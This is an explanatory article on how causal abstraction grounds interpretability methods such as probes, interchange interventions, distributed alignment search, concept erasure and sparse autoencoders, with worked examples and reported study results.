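# How far causal abstraction accounts for probes, gradient attribution, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

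## What causal abstraction requires of an interpretability method

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small algorithm faithfully describes a larger, messier system. To test this, a researcher changes a quantity in the algorithm, makes the matching change in the system, and compares their outputs. If the outputs agree for every such pair of changes, the algorithm is an abstraction of the system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, list applications to weather patterns, human brains and neural networks.

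Every weight and intermediate value in a neural network can be inspected, so in one sense the complete causal account of any output is available from the start. But in a large model that account runs to billions of multiplications, which makes it useless to a human reader. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for algorithms inside neural networks that people can follow, and they need a way to tell a true account from one that is merely plausible. Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as that standard and claim that it gives the whole field a theoretical foundation.

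Four of the most widely used interpretability methods were not derived from causal abstraction. A probe is a classifier or regression trained to predict a concept from a network's internal numbers without changing the network. A concept is a property a person can name, such as sentiment or a running sum. Gradient attribution scores inputs or internal numbers by the derivative of the output with respect to them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that learns to reconstruct a network's internal numbers from a large set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the internal numbers to change what the network does. How far causal abstraction accounts for these methods depends on what its definition requires.

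### Activations, causal models and interventions

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's vector of numbers into a new vector, called an activation. A language model does this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so each activation belongs to a particular layer, token and input.

Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, the values each variable can take, and one mechanism per variable. The mechanism is a function that gives the variable's value from the values of the others. A network fits this definition without simplification. Its variables are its activations, and its mechanisms are the equations that connect one layer to the next. The network, described this way, is the low-level model.

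Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant and recomputing everything downstream. In a two-variable model from the same paper, X is a digit that is 0 by default, and Y is true whenever X is above 5. Someone who observes that Y is true can infer that X is above 5, but not if they set Y to true themselves, because the intervention removes Y's dependence on X and leaves X at 0. Such interventions are crude at best in a brain or an economy, but in a neural network the experimenter can read any activation and overwrite it exactly.

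The following network is small enough to check by hand, and it serves as the running example for all four methods. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1. It has three hidden units and one output:

- h1 = a + b
- h2 = a + b
- h3 = 0
- output = min(1, h1) + h3

The output is 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The unit h2 holds the same number as h1, but no later computation uses it. The unit h3 is 0 for every input, but if someone set it to another number, the output calculation would add that number in.

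Now suppose a researcher proposes that the network works by counting. Their high-level model has one intermediate variable, S = a + b, and outputs 1 if S is at least 1.

### The definition, step by step

The network and the counting algorithm give the same output on all four possible inputs. Many other algorithms would too, including one that looks up the answer in a four-row table. For the counting algorithm to be a causal abstraction of the network, the network must also reach its answer through something that corresponds to S.

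Answering that requires an alignment map, which specifies the part of the activations that represents each high-level variable. In Geiger and colleagues' version, each high-level variable gets its own cluster of low-level variables. Clusters cannot overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none. Each cluster has a function that converts its values into a value of the high-level variable. In the example, S gets the cluster containing only h1, the function is S = h1, and h2 and h3 belong to no cluster.

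The alignment map also determines which interventions on the network match which interventions on the algorithm. It maps the network states in which h1 is 2 to exactly the algorithm states in which S is 2, so setting h1 to 2 in the network matches setting S to 2 in the algorithm.

What remains is to compare outcomes. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, i for an intervention on the network, ω(i) for its match on the algorithm, and τ for the translation of network states into algorithm states. The requirement is:

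τ(state of L under i) = state of H under ω(i)

One can get from an intervention on the network to a state of the algorithm either by running the network under the intervention and translating the result, or by translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both methods produce the same state for every intervention tested.

The choice of permitted interventions is part of the claim. Setting h3 to 5 gives an output of 5 or 6, and the counting algorithm can produce neither. The algorithm therefore describes the example network correctly only if the test leaves h3 at the value that real inputs give it. Beckers and Halpern describe the same situation for causal models in general in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). Their example is a high-level model that fails their strictest test but becomes a "sensible and useful" abstraction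 once they rule out one kind of low-level intervention.

Abstraction discards information, and Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment does so through three operations. It can drop variables, merge several variables into one, or merge several values of a variable into one. In the example, dropping h2 and h3 is enough to get S. But a researcher could also merge the values 1 and 2 into a single value, "at least one". The resulting algorithm has a yes-or-no variable instead of a count, and it passes every test that the counting algorithm passes. So the definition alone does not decide whether this network counts. Geiger and colleagues compare this choice to an old example in philosophy. If a bird pecks at anything red, it is misleading to say that crimson made it peck, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. By that reasoning, the yes-or-no variable better describes what drives the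 output, even though h1 contains the count.

### Where the definition came from

The theory started with a problem about causal models in general. Rubenstein and colleagues asked in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) when two models can count as consistent descriptions of one system. Zhang (2024) recounts their motivating case in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*. Experiments seemed to show both that raising total cholesterol increases the risk of heart disease and that it lowers the risk. The findings conflicted because total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently, so raising the total has no single effect.

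Rubenstein and colleagues called a coarse model an exact transformation of a detailed one if every permitted intervention on the detailed model has a counterpart on the coarse model that yields the same probability distribution over the coarse variables. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) summarizes this as interventions and transformations commuting. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledged that they had no criterion for choosing among the many exact transformations a model may have.

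Beckers and Halpern thought the definition was too permissive. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a coarse model that still qualifies after the causal link between two of its variables has disappeared, because the probabilities happen to match. Beckers and Halpern's replacement, τ-abstraction, takes probabilities out of the relation and derives the matching of interventions from the translation of states, so that nobody can choose the matching separately. They then added two stricter grades. A strong abstraction allows every possible intervention on the high-level model. A constructive abstraction also requires the non-overlapping clusters described above, so that each high-level variable has its own place in the low-level model. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that under minor technical conditions strong abstractions would always be constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically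 Unified* (2025) presents strong abstractions that are not. Interpretability researchers mostly want the constructive kind, because they are trying to locate concepts in the network.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so an all-or-nothing relation is of little use for them. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern defined a graded relation that scores a high-level model by its worst disagreement with the low-level one. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose the similarity measure, the distribution of interventions and how to summarise the scores, so two "degrees of abstraction" are comparable only if all three choices are the same.

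Chalupka and colleagues applied related ideas to deep learning models in 2015. Interpretability now draws on the line of work that includes *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), in which Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts adopted Beckers and Halpern's definitions and tested the language model BERT against them.

### Interchange interventions

Applying the definition to a real network requires choosing what values to set the activations to. Most possible vectors never occur when the network processes an actual input, and it is unclear what value of a high-level variable such as S they should represent. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, uses values taken from the network itself. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records some of its activations, then runs it on another input, the base, and overwrites those same activations with the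 recorded ones. In the high-level model, the experimenter sets the matching variable to the value it would have on the source, while everything else follows from the base.

In the example, let the base be (0, 0) and the source (1, 0). Without an intervention, the network outputs 0 on the base. When S is taken from the source, the counting algorithm outputs 1. Replacing h1 in the network with its source value changes it from 0 to 1, and the network's output becomes 1, matching the algorithm. Replacing h2 also changes it from 0 to 1, but the network's output remains 0.

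Geiger and colleagues work through a larger case, in which the task is to decide, given two pairs of shapes, whether both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has one true-or-false variable for each pair and compares the two. If the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is false. If the first pair's variable is then replaced with its value from a source input that begins with a square and a triangle, both variables are false and the answer becomes true. A network that implements the algorithm must change its answer in the same way under the corresponding intervention, although the shapes in its base input stay the same. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which make 6,561 combinations of a base and one source and 531,441 of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues built a network by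 hand to implement the algorithm and used a program to confirm that it passes this test.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means all the interventions have the same effect in both models. If the base and source inputs are identical in every intervention, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

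The example network has four possible inputs and therefore 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Exchanging h1 makes the output follow the source in all 16, as the algorithm predicts, so the IIA is 100%. Exchanging h2 never changes the output, so the output agrees with the prediction only when base and source would have given the same output. That happens when both are (0, 0), which is one pair, or when both contain at least one 1, which is nine pairs. The IIA for h2 is therefore 10/16, or 62.5%.

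So a unit with no effect on the output scores 62.5%, and an IIA score means little unless we know what an irrelevant unit would score. The score also depends on which pairs the experimenter uses. On just the six pairs where the prediction differs from the base's own output, h1 still scores 100%, but h2 drops to zero.

The third unit fails before any exchange. Since h3 is 0 for every input, no function can map its value to S = 0, S = 1 and S = 2. Geiger and colleagues note that, in general, an abstraction does not hold under a given alignment if two inputs produce the same activation but require different high-level values.

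### Distributed alignment search

Each unit in the example has at most one job, but in trained networks a unit commonly helps represent several concepts, and a concept is commonly spread over many units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that stores two bits in two units along axes tilted by 20 degrees. For the bits (1, 0), the units hold about 0.94 and −0.34. If the base is (0, 0), the source is (1, 0), and the experimenter replaces only the base's first unit with the source's, the rest of the network, which undoes the tilt, receives about 0.88 for the first bit and 0.32 for the second. No input produces that combination. If the experimenter instead rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, replaces the first coordinate and then restores the tilt, the rest of the network receives exactly (1, 0).

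Nobody knows the right angle for a real network in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS transforms an activation h into z = Qᵀh, where Q is a rotation matrix, and uses certain coordinates of z to represent a high-level variable. For many pairs of base and source inputs, it replaces the base's values for those coordinates with the source's, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts Q by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the high-level model's output under the matching replacement. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity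 that plays no part in the behaviour.

The 2023 experiments found perfect alignments for equality between two objects and for entailment between two words, as "dog" entails "animal". The part of the activation that represented entailment, unlike the part that represented equality, broke down further into parts that represented the identity of each word. A perfect score for a variable therefore doesn't show whether its representation is made up of representations of other things.

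The original DAS required a manual search for the number of coordinates a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu et al., 2023) made that search part of the learning and applied the resulting method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, on a simple numerical reasoning task. DAS restricts the alignment map to rotations, which is a substantive assumption about how networks store information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any algorithm can be aligned with any network if the alignment map is unrestricted.

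### Four requirements, and two ways to meet the theory

For someone who wants to establish that a network uses a concept in a particular way, the definition comes down to four requirements:

1. There must be a high-level model that contains the concept as a variable, with mechanisms that say what it depends on and what depends on it. In the example this is the algorithm with S.
2. There must be an alignment map from activations to that variable, such as "h1 stands for S".
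3. The experimenter must intervene on both models in matching ways, for instance by exchanging h1 in the network and S in the algorithm.
4. The experimenter must compare the outcomes, and judge the agreement against what an irrelevant part of the network would score.

The first requirement is the easiest to overlook, because a high-level model can be present without containing the concept. An example is ablation, which removes information from an activation, for instance by setting it to zero or to its mean. Geiger and colleagues represent an ablation study with a high-level model of three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the experimenter has erased the concept. This model formally meets the theory's requirements. But, as they note, no variable stands for the concept and its possible values, so the study can show that a network uses a concept but not how.

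LIME approximates a network's behaviour near one input with a simpler model. In terms of causal abstraction, its high-level model consists only of an input that causes an output. Geiger and colleagues say that LIME on its own reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between the two.

Geiger and colleagues describe a wide range of methods as special cases of causal abstraction analysis, including activation patching, causal mediation analysis, circuit analysis, concept erasure, sparse autoencoders, DAS and activation steering. They also link the framework to LIME and to integrated gradients, a form of gradient attribution. Calling a method a special case can mean either of two things, a distinction that this reference draws and their paper does not. A method is expressible if someone can redescribe it in the framework's terms. A method is derivable if the definition of causal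 abstraction itself gives a reason to run it, so that someone who knew only the definition, and wanted to check an algorithm against a network, would arrive at the method.

Interchange interventions can be derived from the definition of causal abstraction because they carry out its matched interventions on a real network. DAS can be derived too, because its training objective is the agreement that the definition requires. LIME can be expressed in terms of causal abstraction but not derived from it. Ablation is a mixed case. It intervenes on the network, but there is no reason in the definition to prefer erasing a concept to exchanging its value, and exchanging the value is more informative.

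Showing that a method can be expressed in causal abstraction establishes little by itself, because the framework is so permissive. Its most general kind of intervention, which Geiger and colleagues call an interventional, includes every function from causal models to causal models with the same variables and values, so it covers almost anything one might do to a network. They impose more structure when they define features, and they defend the generality because a common language allows methods to be compared like for like. This is a real benefit, since it makes it possible to state exactly what a given method lacks. Translating probes, gradients, SAEs or steering vectors into the framework always requires something that is not part of the method.

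Methods can also be classified by the kind of question they can answer. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to found the modern theory of causation, distinguished three levels, which *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies to interpretability. Questions of association are about whether two things go together. In the example network, h2 predicts the output perfectly. Questions of intervention are about what happens if someone changes one of them. Exchanging h2 does not change the output. Counterfactual questions are about a single case that has already happened. For example, if the input was (0, 0) and the output was 0, the output would have been 1 had h1 been 2. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the next. *Position* places probing at the first level and activation patching at the second, because patching usually supports claims about average effects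 over a set of prompts, and a counterfactual claim must also specify what stays fixed.

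## Probing classifiers and the evidence from decoding

Probes provide evidence of an association between a network's activations and a property of its inputs. To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activation at one layer for each input, and fits a second, usually much smaller model to predict the labels from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that labels the sentiment of a text, and a probe that predicts each word's part of speech from that network's activations.

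In the running example, the concept is S = a + b, and the activation is the vector (h1, h2, h3). The four inputs produce the activations (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0), with labels 0, 1, 1 and 2. A linear probe multiplies each unit by a weight and adds up the results. The weights (0, 1, 0), which use only h2, predict S without error.

A probe's accuracy measures different things depending on how complex the probe is allowed to be. Geiger and colleagues note that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the concept. Mutual information is little help in finding out what the network itself computes. Each layer is a function of the layer before it, so no layer can hold more information about a concept than the input does, and a powerful enough probe could decode the concept straight from the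 text. A restricted probe instead measures usable information, which is the information a model of the permitted kind can extract.

Most researchers restrict the probe to linear functions. Belinkov quotes an early argument for this restriction, that a more complex probe might infer features the network never uses. The argument has some merit because a network's next layer usually begins with a linear operation too, so it could extract whatever a linear probe extracts, although it may not.

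### Controls on decoding

A probe's accuracy, such as Belinkov's figure of 87.8%, means little without a baseline. Some researchers compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Others train the same probe on a randomised version of the network, and find that it can decode a good deal even from random features.

Hewitt and Liang worried in 2019 that a probe's score might reflect the probe more than the network, since a probe can memorise its training data. As Belinkov recounts, they built control tasks by randomising the labels, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. They defined selectivity as the probe's performance on the real task minus its performance on the control. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and non-linear ones low selectivity, even when accuracy was high. The method suits properties of individual words, but it is less clear how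 to apply it to properties of whole sentences.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) challenged a different inference by building training sets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, which made the property useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations of networks trained on these sets. A network can evidently encode a property as a by-product of other computation.

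A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the concept. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested this by changing the grammatical gender of a noun in Spanish sentences, along with every word that agrees with it, and leaving the rest unchanged. The edits break the usual link between gender and context, as when a sentence about a woman giving birth becomes one about a man giving birth. Probes that predicted gender from sentence-level activations with over 90% accuracy fell to about 60%, close to chance, once the data included edited sentences.

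All these controls test whether an activation encodes the concept. A probe could pass them all even if the network doesn't use the information the probe decodes.

### Why decoding cannot show use

The limit is easy to prove. Write the network as f(x) = c(h(x)), where h computes the activation at the probed layer and c computes the output from that activation. The probe's training data are pairs (h(x), z(x)), where z(x) is the label for input x. The training procedure computes the probe's weights from these pairs without using c.

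Replacing c with any other function c′ leaves every training pair unchanged, so the same procedure returns the same probe, with the same accuracy and selectivity. The probe therefore cannot show whether the network uses some part of the activation, because that depends on c.

A second network could have the same three hidden units as the example but the output min(1, h2) + h3. It agrees with the original on all four inputs, and the probe (0, 1, 0) is perfect in both. Replacing h2 with its value on a source input never changes the original network's output, but in the second network it makes the output match the source input's output in all 16 pairs. Training the probe on the networks' own outputs would not distinguish them either, because those outputs are identical.

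Belinkov attributes this disconnect to training in two separate steps. Researchers first train the network on its original task, then train the probe without reference to that task. They can take the later layers into account, for example by choosing among several probes based on the effects of intervening on the network. The evidence about whether the network uses the information then comes from the interventions.

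### From a probe to an interchange intervention

Geiger and colleagues show how to use causal abstraction to test a linear probe. Let W be the probe's weight matrix. Its row space consists of all linear combinations of its rows. Its null space consists of the directions at right angles to every row, so moving an activation along them doesn't change the probe's prediction. The experimenter picks perpendicular unit vectors r1, …, rk that span the row space and uk+1, …, un that span the null space, and rewrites the activation in these coordinates. The first k coordinates then contain all the information the probe uses. If a high-level model has a variable for the concept, the experimenter can align that variable with these k coordinates and exchange their values between inputs.

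Suppose the probe's weights point in the direction (1, 1, 0). There is one row, so k = 1, and the new axes can be:

- r1 = (1, 1, 0)/√2
- u2 = (1, −1, 0)/√2
- u3 = (0, 0, 1)

Let the base be (0, 0) and the source (1, 0). In the new coordinates the base activation is (0, 0, 0) and the source activation is (√2, 0, 0). Exchanging the first coordinate and rotating back gives (1, 1, 0), so h1 is 1 and the network outputs 1, as the counting algorithm predicts. The other two coordinates are 0 for every input, so the exchange always reproduces the source's entire activation and the IIA is 100%.

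For the probe (0, 1, 0), the row space is simply the h2 axis. Exchanging it means exchanging h2, and the IIA is 62.5%, the score of a unit with no effect on the output. Both directions predict S perfectly. (The first needs weights of ½ and ½.)

Many other probes are just as accurate. Any weights whose first two entries sum to 1 predict S without error, and the third entry can be anything, because h3 is always 0. One such probe is (1, 0, 5). Exchanging the component along that direction, with the same base and source, moves h1 only to about 0.04 and raises h3 to about 0.19. The network then outputs about 0.23 when it should output 1.

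The perfect IIA for (1, 1, 0) shows that the value along this direction controls the output, but it is not evidence about h2 in particular. Half of the direction's weight lies on h2, which no later computation uses. The exchange works because h1 and h2 rise and fall together, so moving along the direction changes h1 by the right amount.

The probe contributed a candidate location for S. The experimenter had to add the rest of the test, which consists of a high-level model in which S affects the output, the hypothesis that the row space represents S, matched interventions on both models, and a comparison of the outcomes. DAS also applies a rotation and then exchanges certain coordinates, but its rotation is selected using the results of interventions, whereas a probe's is selected for predictive accuracy.

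The definition of causal abstraction justifies probing only as a test that can rule out an alignment. An alignment map needs a function from activations to values of S, and an accurate probe is such a function. If no such function exists, as with h3, the abstraction fails, and no intervention is needed to show this. However, a failed linear probe rules out only linear functions.

### Least squares, ridge regression and DAS

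Many probes can decode a concept equally well, so the choice of fitting procedure matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) compares three ways of finding a direction for the same concept in the same activations. Ordinary least squares (OLS) minimises the squared error of the prediction. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. DAS does not optimise for predictive accuracy.

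Their theory concerns the weight each method gives to each principal component, one of a set of perpendicular directions along which activations are uncorrelated. For a component with variance v and covariance c with the concept, over n examples, the weight is:

w = c / (v + λ/n)

OLS is the case λ = 0, where the weight is c/v. Even if a component is unrelated to the concept, its covariance c in a finite sample will differ slightly from zero by chance, typically by an amount proportional to √v. Dividing by v gives a weight proportional to 1/√v, which grows without limit as the variance v shrinks. OLS therefore tends to put large weights on directions in which activations barely vary. Ridge regression prevents this because the denominator cannot fall below λ/n.

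The three-unit network is the extreme case because h3 has zero variance. OLS therefore leaves the weight on h3 undetermined, and (1, 0, 5) counts as an optimal probe. Ridge regression with any positive penalty sets that weight to zero and splits the remaining weight equally between h1 and h2, which gives the direction (1, 1, 0) and an IIA of 100%.

Emneby and colleagues tested the prediction on two networks. The first was a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol well, it has to track the probability of each hidden state, and the correct output for any set of these probabilities is known exactly. They moved its activation along the probe's directions to represent chosen probabilities. The second was Llama-2-7B, which they prompted with sentences of the form "[name] was born in 19". They swapped the activation's component along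 a direction between prompts about two people, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to that of the person the component came from. All errors in the table are mean squared errors.

| Network | Method | Decoding error | Error after intervention | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | OLS | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
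| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.07 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 0° |

In both networks, the direction that decoded best was the worst one to intervene on. On Llama, the three methods rank in the opposite order for decoding and intervention, and intervening on the OLS direction gives an error of 13.7, the same as not intervening at all. Emneby and colleagues scaled birth years to a variance of 1, so the DAS direction accounts for only about 31% of the variation in birth year, compared with 93% for OLS on the data it was fitted to.

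Part of this is ordinary overfitting. With a fifth of the Llama data held out, the OLS error rose from 0.05 on the training portion to 0.38 on the held-out portion, while the ridge error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. A routine held-out test would catch that. The small transformer is more troubling because the OLS probe still decoded about ten times better than ridge on held-out data, yet had almost no effect under intervention. Over 91% of the probe's squared weight was on a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸.

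Components that have no effect individually might still have one in combination, so Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search the space spanned by the 100 components that OLS weighted most heavily in Llama. They found no direction that moved the output. Ridge regression does not succeed just by favouring large variance, since the best ridge direction in Llama had a variance of 3.83 and gave little weight to the largest component, whose variance was 25,570.

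A regularised probe still needs a causal test. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty λ by trying about a dozen values and keeping the one with the lowest error after intervention, so their selection already used causal evidence. Too large a penalty made the Llama direction worse again. Their theory predicts that OLS will miss the direction the network uses, but it does not show that ridge will find it. The theory also covers only regression on continuous quantities, while most probes in practice are logistic classifiers. Even the best directions on Llama left roughly half the error of no intervention.

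### Erasing a concept

Many researchers test a probe by erasing the information it decodes from the network and checking whether the network performs worse. If a network uses part of speech to predict words, erasing part of speech should make its predictions less accurate.

In the three-variable model that Geiger and colleagues use for such studies, the output is the network's normal output when the erasure switch is off. When the switch is on, the output is degraded on some inputs in a way the researcher specified in advance, such as inaccurate captions for images containing dogs, and stays normal on the rest. The alignment map sets the switch to off if the activations are the ones the input would produce, and to on otherwise. The erasure succeeds if the altered network shows the specified degradation and no other change.

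In the running example, setting the component along (1, 1, 0) to zero makes every activation (0, 0, 0), so the network outputs 0 on every input and is right on one input in four. Setting the same component to its average over the four inputs makes every activation (1, 1, 0), so the network always outputs 1 and is right on three in four. Both operations erase S completely, but they give quite different impressions of how much S matters. Erasing (0, 1, 0) changes nothing, which is the correct result.

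The high-level model has a switch in place of S, so it can't represent what would happen if S were 2 instead of 1. An erasure experiment therefore can't test whether different values of S have the same effects in the network as in the counting algorithm.

### Amnesic probing and its rerun

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made erasure the standard follow-up to a probe. They erased properties from BERT's activations with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a linear classifier to predict a property, projects the activations onto the classifier's null space, and repeats both steps until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

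Two controls help explain the damage caused by removing the directions that encode a property. The first removes the same number of random directions, to show how much damage comes from the editing itself. The second gives the correct labels back to the network and retrains the final stage, to show whether losing the property accounts for the damage.

Probes could find the beginnings and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, where always guessing the most common label would score about 59%. Erasing this information did not reduce BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21% for beginnings and 94.32% for ends. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the last. By contrast, erasing information about named entities (such as people and places) cut accuracy to 83.14%, while erasing random directions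 cut it only to 92.56%.

Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (a rank correlation of about 0.09). With six data points, only a very strong correlation would have been detectable, so the result for phrase boundaries is better evidence than the coefficient.

The largest effects were also the least trustworthy. INLP removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations to erase syntactic dependencies, the grammatical relations between words. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.12% to 7.05%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it almost as much, to 12.31%.

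In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties with more precise tools. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean activation and the mean activation of all other classes. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. For dependencies, both methods needed 41 projections. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in percent after each erasure, with the matching random control in brackets. Without erasure, accuracy is 94.12%.

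| Property erased | INLP (Elazar and colleagues) | Mean projection (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) | LEACE (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependencies | 7.05 (12.31) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 12.31 (56.47) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Coarse part of speech | 61.92 (89.65) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

The main conclusion that BERT uses syntactic information still holds, because erasing that information hurts performance far more than erasing the same number of random directions. But the effect is much smaller, with the loss for dependencies falling from 87 points to about 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. The ranking of the properties also changes, and fine-grained part of speech now matters most. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran INLP, erasing random directions hurt performance more than erasing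 the targeted ones for two of the three properties.

The second control supports the same conclusion. After mean projection or LEACE, giving back the correct labels restored accuracy to between 96% and 97% for all three properties. After INLP, accuracy for dependencies recovered only to 87%, which suggests that INLP had removed other information too.

### When erasing and exchanging disagree

Erasing a direction can affect a network's output even if the direction doesn't carry the concept's value in the way a high-level model would need. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a likely case while studying how language models answer yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Some of their questions stipulate facts that contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer.

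One study trained a probe only on questions that agree with common sense and applied it unchanged to 80 questions that don't. In each of eight models, the probe was at least 96.9% accurate at recovering the answer that the stipulated facts support. The models themselves gave that answer on between 35% and 52.5% of the questions. A probe trained on shuffled labels did much worse, so memorisation does not explain the gap.

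Ding and Zhang looked for a direction that carries this distinction. They compared activations on pairs of prompts that differ only in the direction of causation, and took the main direction in which the activations differed. Erasing it at layer 27 of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced the difference between the model's output distributions on the two prompts of a commonsense pair by 96.3%. Erasing a random direction had essentially no effect, so by the logic of amnesic probing, the model uses the direction they found.

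But when Ding and Zhang changed only the value along the direction, accuracy shifted by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying the entire activation from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of the answers the model had got wrong, though at such a late layer the activation may already contain something close to a finished answer. The samples were small, with 30 pairs for the erasure and 42 questions for the copying, and Ding and Zhang call the single-value result a null finding with limited power. That result still shows why erasure alone is weak evidence for an algorithm. The direction helps distinguish the prompts, but no one has shown that its value determines the answer.

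### Splitting a truth probe into latents

A single probe direction may mix parts that the network uses with parts that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two kinds in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that they told to answer factual questions wrongly. Their probe was a published "truth direction", which scored 0.98 at separating true from false statements, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

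One ranking of a sparse autoencoder's 16,384 latents ordered them by how closely each one's direction matches the probe's. Another ordered them by the derivative of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each latent. The two rankings shared only two of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200. That overlap is far more than chance would give, but most of the latents that best match the probe are missing from the top of the derivative ranking.

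Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 latents at a time from the activations and counted how many answers flipped. Removing the 16 that best match the probe flipped 6.1% of answers, compared with 12.1% for 16 that rank high on both lists and 0.8% for 16 random ones. The size of the edit does not explain why the shared latents had more effect than those closest to the probe, since the latter made up more than twice as much of the activation. A further set, chosen by how much each latent contributes to the probe's output, flipped 17.6%. So the probe helped to locate causally important latents, but only once the selection took account of how strongly they fire.

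Tiwari and colleagues also removed the whole truth direction, which flipped 18.1% of answers. They infer that the 16 shared latents recover two-thirds of the direction's effect, but their measurements leave room for doubt. Removing the shared latents changed the probe's reading by only about 5%, whereas removing the direction eliminates the reading entirely. Much of the shared latents' influence therefore probably runs through directions that the probe does not read.

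Another finding from the same study resembles the results on OLS. When Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic probes with different amounts of regularisation, accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 latents with the largest weights changed almost completely. The lists for no regularisation and the strongest regularisation had an overlap of only 0.07 (shared latents as a fraction of all latents on either list). A list of "the features the probe relies on" can therefore depend largely on a setting that hardly affects training accuracy.

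### Where in the network the effect lies

The layer matters as well as the direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both images and text. They computed the difference between a model's average representation of text and its average representation of images, then removed that direction from one block of layers at a time while the model worked on text-only problems.

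In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. In a wider block of early layers, none of 101 random directions matched the effect. The most sensitive layers differed greatly between models. In Liquid, a text model that its developers later trained on images, the effect peaked at layer 27.

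Two of the models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, have separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Probes can decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but Zhang and colleagues found no direction or subspace there whose removal selectively damaged spatial reasoning. In the generation pathway, removing a single direction was enough to do this. These directions come from differences between averages, not from probe weights, so the study does not test probe directions. It does show that the place where a probe decodes a concept can differ from the place where an intervention on it works.

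### Probe directions that control behaviour

Some probe directions pass causal tests. The ridge probe for birth year moved Llama's predicted decade towards the source's decade almost as well as DAS did, although it was trained only for predictive accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on games of Othello, as a precedent for internal states that are both decodable and causal. A board game suits this kind of test because its rules determine which moves are legal in any position, which gives experimenters a ready-made high-level model of what the output should be after they change the represented position.

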